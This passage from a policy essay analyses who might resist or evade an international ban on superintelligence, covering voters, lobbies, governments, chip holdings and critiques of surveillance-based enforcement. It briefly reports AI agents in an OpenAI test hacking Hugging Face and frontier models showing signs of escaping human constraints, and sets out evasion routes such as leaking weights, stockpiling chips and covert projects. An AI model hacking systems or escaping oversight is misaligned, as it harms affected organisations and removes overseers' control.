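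Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans. The count does not show that anyone lost a seat because of AI, since Republicans did badly in general that night and are friendlier to data centres than Democrats are. Republicans whom Public First supported mostly lost too.

### How many people might sympathise

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. But people object to data centres because of noise and electricity bills, and many may never have thought about superintelligence.

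Other polls come closer to the question. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe, or none at all, and only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in the result, and few respondents can have thought hard about a treaty that states might have to enforce by war. Still, the responses were far from the even split de Garis saw in his lecture halls.

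Five percent of American adults is still about 13 million people. Opinion elsewhere may also be friendlier to AI. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index* published in 2025, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. People who like current AI products can still want limits on future ones, but a Chinese government that joined a ban might find it harder to justify to its public than an American government would.

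Some people would defend a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people. Unlike accelerationists, they want to keep an old system, and the draft agreement would leave existing models running. If a government went further and shut those models down, some of its angriest opponents would be people with no interest in superintelligence.

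### Resistance from lawful to unlawful

Opponents have already run electoral and lobbying campaigns against much milder rules than a ban. Industry donors would not need to win many close races to block a treaty, because many senators hold safe seats and 34 of the 100 can always stop one. The American constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president could drop it.

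Opponents have also sued over narrower laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. A ban on publishing AI research would have a close precedent in the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. A federal appeals court found in 1999 that the rules violated free speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards. Papers and program code would have a good claim to the same protection. A training run is harder to defend as speech, and owners of chips idled by a ban would probably do better to seek compensation.

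Publishing model weights before a ban takes effect has a close precedent in the dispute over encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away his encryption program PGP because the US Senate was considering a bill that urged companies to leave the government a way to read encrypted messages. Customs officials investigated him for three years but never charged him. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly without Meta's permission. Nobody has yet released a frontier model to get ahead of a ban. An employee with strong views is more likely to do so than a company, which would be giving away its most valuable asset. A long public debate before the ban would give that employee time to act.

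Cryptocurrency offers a close precedent for moving abroad to escape a ban. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like advanced AI, depends on specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from almost half to zero within months, as miners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere. By early 2022 China's share was back at about a fifth, so many miners had evidently stayed and hidden. AI developers would find both moving and hiding harder. Miners can work alone in small sites with ordinary internet connections, and in 2021 they had plenty of countries to choose from. A ban that covered most of the world would leave AI developers only the countries that had not joined.

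Jezos and bayeslord like the idea of "network states", communities that form online, write their own rules and compete for members. The closest real example is Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras that attracted companies testing gene therapies. The country's Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The host's motives matter more than those of the people seeking refuge, because such a refuge lasts only as long as the host wants it to.

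No AI ban exists yet, so any account of how people would disobey one is a projection. The most likely form is quiet refusal to register chips. After New York required owners of assault weapons to register them in 2013, they registered about 45,000, although the gun industry estimated that there were around a million in the state. Ordinary people would have less to do under the draft agreement. Few of them could afford a chip cluster above its limit, so most owners of such clusters would be companies and universities, which keep accounts and have more to lose from defying the law than a gun owner does.

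Secret research is also only a projection. As of December 2026, no underground group working towards banned AI is publicly documented, and most of what such a group would want to do is still legal. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a network of researchers who share results illegally, some of them because they want AI to replace humanity. They guess that criminalizing the research would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. Of 100,000 trained researchers, that would leave a hundred, enough for a small laboratory if they found one another. That rate is more plausible for the general public than for successionists, who would be giving up what they regard as humanity's purpose.

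The nearest precedent is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had forged ethics papers, and some foreign colleagues knew of the plan and did not report it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case shows that a small team can violate a norm most of its profession follows and keep the work secret until it is done. But he needed only a fertility clinic and ordinary laboratory equipment, while advanced AI still requires thousands of chips.

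### Motive, money and skill

An illegal project would need people who want to defy the law, money for hardware, and the ability to train a frontier model. No study has measured how these are spread among opponents of a ban, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Group | Motive to defy a ban | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists | Strong among the committed | Modest, with some rich sympathisers | Mixed; includes engineers and founders |
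| Successionists | Strong among the committed | Little of their own | A few leading researchers |
| Open-weights developers | Mostly to keep publishing | From very little to very large | High |
| Right-to-compute campaigners | To protect lawful ownership | Modest | Mostly legal and political |
| AI companies and their investors | Profit, which a ban would remove | Very large | The highest |
| Users attached to a model | To keep one existing system | Little | Little |

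The companies come closest to having the necessary money and skill, but they are badly placed to break the law. They have shareholders, known buildings and customers who would stop paying for an illegal product. They also disagree among themselves. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both warned that AI could escape control, according to 박. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act the week Sanders unveiled his bill.

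The combination could arise if one very rich believer hired researchers whom the ban had put out of work. At 2025 prices, the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future would have bought some 1,600 H100s. Running at the speed assumed for the draft agreement's limits, these chips would reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a week, and a hundred times that much in about two years. This estimate leaves out buildings, power and salaries, and neither man has shown any sign of wanting to break a law. But it suggests that many rich people could afford a banned training run, and that a regime would have to rely on controlling the chips and the people who know how to use them.

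Those researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement, which would be simpler than going underground. Its government could offer them chips, legal protection and a salary, so they would need only a reason to move.

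## Governments that might refuse, and their reasons

Researchers who wanted to continue banned work abroad would need a government willing to host them. Nobody has yet asked a government to sign a ban on superintelligence, so the best available guide to which might refuse is what officials have said about weaker measures. This guide is imperfect because a government that dislikes a UN panel might still accept a treaty if it came to fear for its survival, and one that praises human control might refuse to admit inspectors. Officials have objected to the weaker measures on grounds of sovereignty, security and economic growth, and some resent any arrangement that would preserve the leading countries' advantage.

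### Sovereignty

The United States has given the bluntest refusal so far. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He wanted to leave the matter to sovereign nations. Vladimir Putin made a similar argument from a weaker position that November, when he told a Moscow conference that Russia could not depend on other countries' language models because its sovereignty was at stake.

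Kratsios was objecting to international bodies, not to agreements. The day before he spoke, Trump proposed in his own UN speech an AI system for verifying the treaty against biological weapons. The United States and China would run the draft agreement, so the sovereignty objection is much weaker for them but stronger for all other countries, which would have no vote.

Countries that refuse a ban could cite the joint declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping made in Shenzhen in November 2026, which calls "the principle of state consent" paramount (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The three leaders had the International Criminal Court in mind, and the declaration does not mention AI. But if they later coerced a country that refused a ban, they would have to explain why consent protects their own officials from a court but does not protect that country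 from a blockade. Putin added that the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argued more harshly that the three agree on little except that none of them should answer to courts, treaty limits or anyone else.

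### Security against a rival

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology was getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

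Vance would have less reason to refuse if American inspectors could confirm that China had stopped. But armed forces dislike inspection as much as they dislike falling behind. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects states to resist opening military data centres and classified research programmes. Even an honest government would be asked to open them, because its rivals could not tell from outside whether it was cheating. Satellite images, electricity supply data and chip sales records could provide some of the evidence without a visit.

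Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent applies only partly, because AI chips are smaller and more numerous than missiles and bombers and, unlike them, are commercially profitable. He considers a refusal to accept verification reversible, unlike the spread of hardware or better training methods, because leaders can change their minds.

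He also describes how a government that expects a ban could make matters worse by stockpiling chips to keep some unmonitored capacity. Long public negotiations would give it time to do so, and the stockpile could then strengthen its position whether or not it signed the treaty.

Many governments worry more about a neighbour than about a superpower. Israel worries about Iran, and India about Pakistan and China. If the United States and China enforced the ban, such governments would have to trust them to catch a neighbour's cheating, and India would be relying partly on a rival.

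### Economic development

In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron criticised new European rules on large models, which would apply to the French developer Mistral. He said Europe risked regulating "things that we will no longer produce or invent". Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, raised the concern of poorer countries at the Paris AI summit in February 2025: "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South."

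How much such countries would lose under a ban depends on its design. Under the draft agreement, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could keep renting out its chips to run existing models, and an Indian company could still build medical software. The UAE and India would both give up a share in future general-purpose models, whose value nobody can estimate well. A country that trains no large models would lose little at first, but its government may still refuse because a ban would take away the chance to catch up.

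Governments will probably have to give up more to accept a ban as time passes. Barnett expects economies, armies and private life to come to depend on AI, and notes that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Access to current models would do little for investors who had paid for growth that the treaty then forbade.

### India's case against a two-tier order

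The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then refused to sign it. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for a treaty with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and Indian diplomats thought the final text lacked it. Their delegate, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that countries like India could tolerate "nuclear weapons apartheid" but not "atomic apartheid" in peaceful technology. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, returned to the phrase in a *Foreign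 Affairs* essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that when members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they made the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers permanent. If those powers still treated the bomb as a source of security and power, he saw no reason for India to do without it.

Sceptics reply that the principle happened to suit India's interests. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, so India had a military motive. But its conduct elsewhere suggests the principle matters too. India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids the same weapons to every member, and by 2009 it had destroyed a stockpile it had earlier denied having. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2010.

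India also eventually benefited from refusing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty. A government that remembers this could reasonably expect to stay out of an AI treaty and still get good terms later.

India has had no occasion to use the argument against a ban on superintelligence, but a similar one came up in the dispute over American chip exports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and Russia could buy none, and most other countries faced limits. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that India and Israel both complained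 about being left out of the top group. A country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. Carnegie's analysts thought this was enough for most countries but too little for India. They also wanted a clear route into the top group, to counter the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. Friendly governments that objected to a limit on purchases would presumably object more to foreign inspectors and a ban lasting decades.

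China has made the political argument most openly. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had since formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. China would be an awkward guarantor for a two-power ban because it would be enforcing the kind of order it has told its partners it opposes.

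The draft agreement resembles the chemical treaty in that its ban on superintelligence binds the United States and China as strictly as India, and stops their companies from training larger models. It resembles the nuclear treaty in that those companies could keep selling the best existing models, most of the world's AI chips would remain in American data centres, and India would have no seat on the council that sets the thresholds. MIRI's earlier version included elected members, which would have given India a better chance of a say. A treaty with equal obligations and a wider vote would remove much of India's traditional objection, but it would not persuade a government that simply wanted the technology.

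### Paris, New York and Shenzhen

In February 2025 about sixty governments, including those of China, India and France, signed a non-binding statement at the Paris summit in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". British officials had almost the opposite complaint, that the text was vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Refusal to sign such statements is therefore a poor guide to which countries would resist a ban.

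Washington's position hardened at the UN after Kratsios's speech that September. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 voted in favour. Seven months later the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face. Aguirre recounts that Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for stronger controls that week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

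Trump rejected any international scheme but was more willing to talk to China directly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during his visit to Beijing in May 2026. When Xi came to Washington in September, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems smarter than humans. Both governments announced the channel, but it was unclear which incidents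 would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued such steps even though the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as meaning that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because commanders choose most targets after an operation has begun. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. China's summary of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.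 relations* (2026), quotes Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. By contrast, when Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2024, both governments recorded in writing that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Occasion | In writing | Only spoken or reported | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement of principles, without the US or Britain | Each refuser's reasons | Any limit on development |
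| Washington, September 2026 | A US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Xi's call for safeguards and Trump's resistance | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination on AI risks, in China's summary | Human involvement in military decisions | Which decisions, and how to check |
| London, November 2026 | A British proposal for the G20 in 2027 | None | Final text, signatories and enforcement |

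None of these texts limits what anyone may train, but Chinese officials have at least begun to discuss the danger in the terms that advocates of a ban use. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on doctrine, so the essay probably reflects concern near the top, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

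On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In parliament, he read from a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's view is that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

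The compact would be much weaker than a ban, which Burnham's government had declined to support in the autumn. The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, but they include the United States, China, Russia, India, France and Saudi Arabia, so the negotiations would at least show which of them object to which obligations.

### Refusing to sign and being able to build

A refusal matters most when the government has chips, electricity and people who can train large models. None of the countries below is close to the United States or China in these resources. In early 2025, Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China, although the survey covered only a fraction of the world's total. Barnett points out that the absolute number of chips in smaller countries is nevertheless growing fast, and those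 enforcing a ban would have to worry about absolute numbers.

No complete public count exists for any of these countries. The figures below are dated examples of purchases, licences and plans, and some national totals are certainly larger by now. Conversions to H100 equivalents are based on the chips' speed at 16-bit precision. By that measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and each of its newer Blackwell chips counts as somewhat more than two.

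| Country | Attitude to limits | Hardware on the public record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Eager for growth, close to Washington | US licences in 2025 for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for one company in each country (about 88,000 H100-equivalents each) | American suppliers and few local researchers |
| India | Wants access and dislikes unequal treaties | About 38,000 chips of mixed types in a government programme (2025) | Imported chips |
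| France | Favours controls, protects its own industry | 18,000 Blackwell chips in Mistral's first-phase plan of 2025 (about 45,000 H100-equivalents) | Imported chips |
| Israel | Accepts little outside inspection | About 4,000 Blackwell chips at one site opened in 2025 (about 9,000 H100-equivalents) | Small size, reliance on the US |
| Russia | Rejects dependence on foreign AI | About 3,800 A100s in three Yandex supercomputers (2021; about 1,200 H100-equivalents) | Sanctions and emigration of engineers |
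| North Korea | Has left or defied similar regimes | No large cluster publicly known | Chips, power and experience |

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, even Yandex's three machines together could reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. They would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the scale of Grok-3. The chips licensed for one Gulf company could reach that scale in about two weeks if they worked as one cluster. So most of these countries could break the treaty's rules with hardware they own or have ordered, but only some could soon match the scale of American companies' training runs in 2025. Neither would amount to building superintelligence, and whether a defector could do that is a separate question.

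The Gulf states have the most hardware but perhaps the least freedom to use it against the wishes of the United States. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt data centre campus, which would use as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. But American companies supply the chips and will run much of the campus, and the United States licenses every large shipment. If the Emirates refused to join a ban that the United States was enforcing, they could not replace their chips. If the United States opposed the ban, the campus would be an excellent refuge for developers from countries that had joined.

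Macron wants stronger controls, yet France has more of what an independent project needs than any other country in the table: a company that trains its own large models, many excellent researchers and plentiful nuclear power. It also has a tradition of refusing to let Washington decide its security. France tested a bomb in 1960 and declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power. It promised to behave as if it were a member, and joined in 1992. If France refused to join an AI treaty, it could do the same, keeping to the limits without accepting inspectors.

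Israel might refuse because it does not want outsiders to know exactly what it has, which is also why it has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has strong AI researchers and a large Nvidia research operation, but its known clusters are modest and it relies on American arms and diplomatic support. India has far more engineers and an enormous market, so it would be costly to punish. Its government programme was designed to rent subsidised chips to many users rather than to train one large model, so India would have to gather the chips in one place for a large training run.

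Of the governments that might refuse, Russia and North Korea are the most hostile and have the least hardware. Russian companies train language models, and Putin has strong reasons to resist a regime led by Washington, but sanctions force Russian buyers to get advanced chips through intermediaries. North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, has surprisingly good access to money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At 2025 prices, that was enough to buy about 48,000 H100 chips, though North Korea would have needed a large supplier willing to sell them and enough electricity to run them. Its main difficulty is turning stolen money into a working data centre and a team that knows how to use it.

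### If Washington or Beijing refuses

The plans rely on the United States and China, the two countries that could build the forbidden system soonest, to prevent it, but the United States currently rejects the idea. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says his concern is innovation. The AI Futures Project sets its deal in 2029, and Trump's term ends that January, so his successor may make the American decision.

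That successor would face the same wary voters and well-funded lobbies. Barnett warns that AI companies may also use their own models to turn public opinion against restraint. Members of Trump's cabinet have also disagreed with each other. Reuters reported that Bessent played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips.

A government that joined a ban could later leave it. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the United States would keep to a ban after its next election, and China might keep a secret project in case it did not.

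Xi faces no such vote and could join quickly. He has spoken in favour of human control and common rules for years, but this commits him to little while the United States refuses to negotiate any. A real offer would force him to weigh those statements against his government's plan to have AI agents and devices in use across 90 percent of the economy's key sectors by 2030. Existing models could serve much of that plan, but officials and companies expect better ones. Chinese state media and commentators have also been suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times, they said Washington sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

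Bessent unintentionally gave China a reason for caution. He said that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, that Chinese companies had ordered few, and that China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips. If he is right, a freeze would preserve an American lead in hardware, and Chinese officials could make India's old argument. The draft agreement would reduce that advantage by stopping the large training runs in which it matters most, but American companies would still have more chips for everything the agreement allowed.

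A dispute unrelated to AI could also end the arrangement. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to keep doing the right thing on Taiwan and avoid "major setbacks" in relations, according to Xinhua. Barnett thinks a war between the two countries would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI and give both a reason to build more powerful systems. He thinks such changes would be hard to reverse. He also warns that a world with more independent powers would cause trouble even in peacetime, because Washington and Beijing could no longer count on friendly countries to follow their lead.

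Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably have the will to enforce the ban on others. That is plausible for the leaders who sign, but a thirty-year ban would also require their successors to share the fear, through at least seven American presidential elections and at least one change of leader in China.

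## The case that enforcement would do more harm than good

Some critics, including several who take the danger from AI seriously, think nobody should have the power that enforcing a ban would require. One is an essayist who writes as thedavidsj and has advised the US government on export controls for AI chips. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he argues that advocates weigh the danger of continuing against the drawbacks of a delay but leave out the danger from the controls themselves. Whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power might use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. He thinks this risk is probably greater than the one the controls would reduce, particularly while democracies are weakening.

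Plan A attracted many detailed objections when it appeared in July 2026. Several of them apply to MIRI's draft agreement too.

### Surveillance of chips and their users

The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, granted that the planners want to prevent tyranny. But he thought their proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and privacy. Others called the plan a "global panopticon".

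Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that most of the proposed rules are ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, companies that buy the chips and data centres that house them would register with the government and admit inspectors. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs.

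Alexander compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. Such paperwork for a few large companies would not amount to a police state, though how much inspectors would have to do in practice is a separate question. But Alexander acknowledges that the drug rules track individuals, since pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can see. Plan A would also eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time, whereas no foreign government has that power over a Xanax factory.

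Thedavidsj replies that AI chips are harder to control than uranium, to which advocates often compare them. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can police the first without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors have to learn what people are doing with them. He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

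AI chips also do much the same mathematics as the graphics cards in home computers, but far more efficiently. Alexander's defence depends on this difference in efficiency. He says the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of such devices seemed likely to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments would cap production with tradable permits or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. This would not affect existing laptops but would give the state a say in what future ones could compute.

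The draft agreement tries to avoid that outcome by restricting research. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the limit of 16 H100s would otherwise have to fall below a single chip within three years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Restricting research spares computer owners from monitoring but subjects researchers to it. The MIRI team estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This would affect far fewer people, but each of them would find it much more intrusive than a chip inspection.

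Enforcement could also expose what people tell their AI. According to the July 2026 essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would let governments attach optical taps to almost all the computers that run AI and read the data in plain text. Optical taps copy the data passing through fibre cables. Because nearly the whole economy would run on AI in this scenario, whoever controlled the taps could read a company's product designs or a candidate's election strategy.

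Plan A includes a promise of "zero data retention" for some users, meaning that the provider keeps no record of their conversations. According to the essay, this promise would cover consumer services running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and a probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million. Up to 100 billion would run with neither, so the full promise would cover about a millionth of the total, and only for relatively weak models. The essayist adds that the plan has elaborate ways to stop the two countries from cheating each other, but none to stop either from breaking its promise to users.

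One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be worse on every other path except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have leading models and the public would see less of how they worked. He offered to drop the ban on open weights and to extend the privacy promise to much more of the computing. Defenders also note that Americans already have little privacy of this kind. Alexander recalls that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, months before the user killed eight people in Canada. But a government today generally has to demand such records from the company and give a reason, a step that a permanent tap would remove.

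A company can avoid the taps by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The essayist compares this option to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, since they could switch to it if a government began to target them. Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this "a genuine cost to freedom", although he expects few companies by then would give away a model that cost billions to train.

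### Whether only outlaws would build it

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) adapts an old slogan about guns: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it." If Western countries stopped developing it, its writer argues, China would go ahead unchecked, North Korea or Iran might build superintelligence in secret, and criminals could work from leaked code. He thinks the only defence against a bad superintelligence is a good one. He also believes humanity has a cosmic duty to create such minds, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

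This is a strong objection to a ban limited to the West, and MIRI's team concede that a partial ban could hand the lead to reckless developers. It is much weaker against a ban that includes China, the only country he names that is near the frontier. The coalition would try to deny the others the thousands of chips they would need, though this would get harder as the computing power needed for a given capability fell. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might be reckless enough to proceed anyway, which is why If Anyone Builds It calls for strict enforcement as well as a treaty.

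In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the planners estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team's model gave such a project roughly a 10 percent chance of secretly building AI better than the top human experts before 2040. The planner put the chance that the deal itself would dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50 percent. These are guesses by people who favour the plan, but they suggest that the deal is much more likely to break down than to be defeated by a secret project.

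The slogan also assumes that a superintelligence would obey whoever built it. If MIRI is right that nobody could control one built with present methods, a well-meaning developer who built one first would be as dangerous as a criminal, and there would be no "good" superintelligence to use as a defence. If developers learn to control such systems, it matters a great deal who has the first one, and the case for letting responsible companies continue becomes much stronger.

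### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the planners worry about the wrong institution, because the horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. The AI Futures Project quotes his critique at length in its reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Plan A would give governments control over research and computing. Its inspections could catch a country that broke the deal, but they were not designed to catch a government that used its new powers against its own citizens. Krier says that moving power from companies to the state only changes who has control. The objection applies more strongly to the draft agreement than to Plan A, because the agreement reserves the main decisions for two governments, one of them a one-party state.

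Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a repressive government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that unrestrained development would concentrate power far more. If a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with minimal public oversight and few ways to remove them. They say a ban would prevent this and allow time to build institutions that could govern such a system. They propose to restrain the enforcers through narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among countries.

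This reply covers both ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong. If nobody can control it, the ban prevents a catastrophe, and if somebody can, the ban prevents that person from becoming a dictator. But the reply fails if superintelligence is not coming, because governments would have gained new powers for nothing. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers whether it is coming the main question. He finds it striking that opponents who call Plan A a threat to freedom seem to see no such threat in superintelligence itself. He thinks their position makes sense if AI is a normal technology but not if superintelligence is almost certain by 2040, and he does not know which is true. Zvi, who quotes Buterin approvingly, says that people who equate controls on computing with dictatorship mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. He offers no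 survey, and thedavidsj, who considers the danger from misaligned AI real, is an exception.

The AI Futures Project replies to Krier that the American government already has most of the powers he fears. A president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block the release of a model through export controls. It argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. A reader commenting on the response objected that presidents spend political capital when they use such powers and may lose in court. Those obstacles make the existing powers safer than one the government exercises every day.

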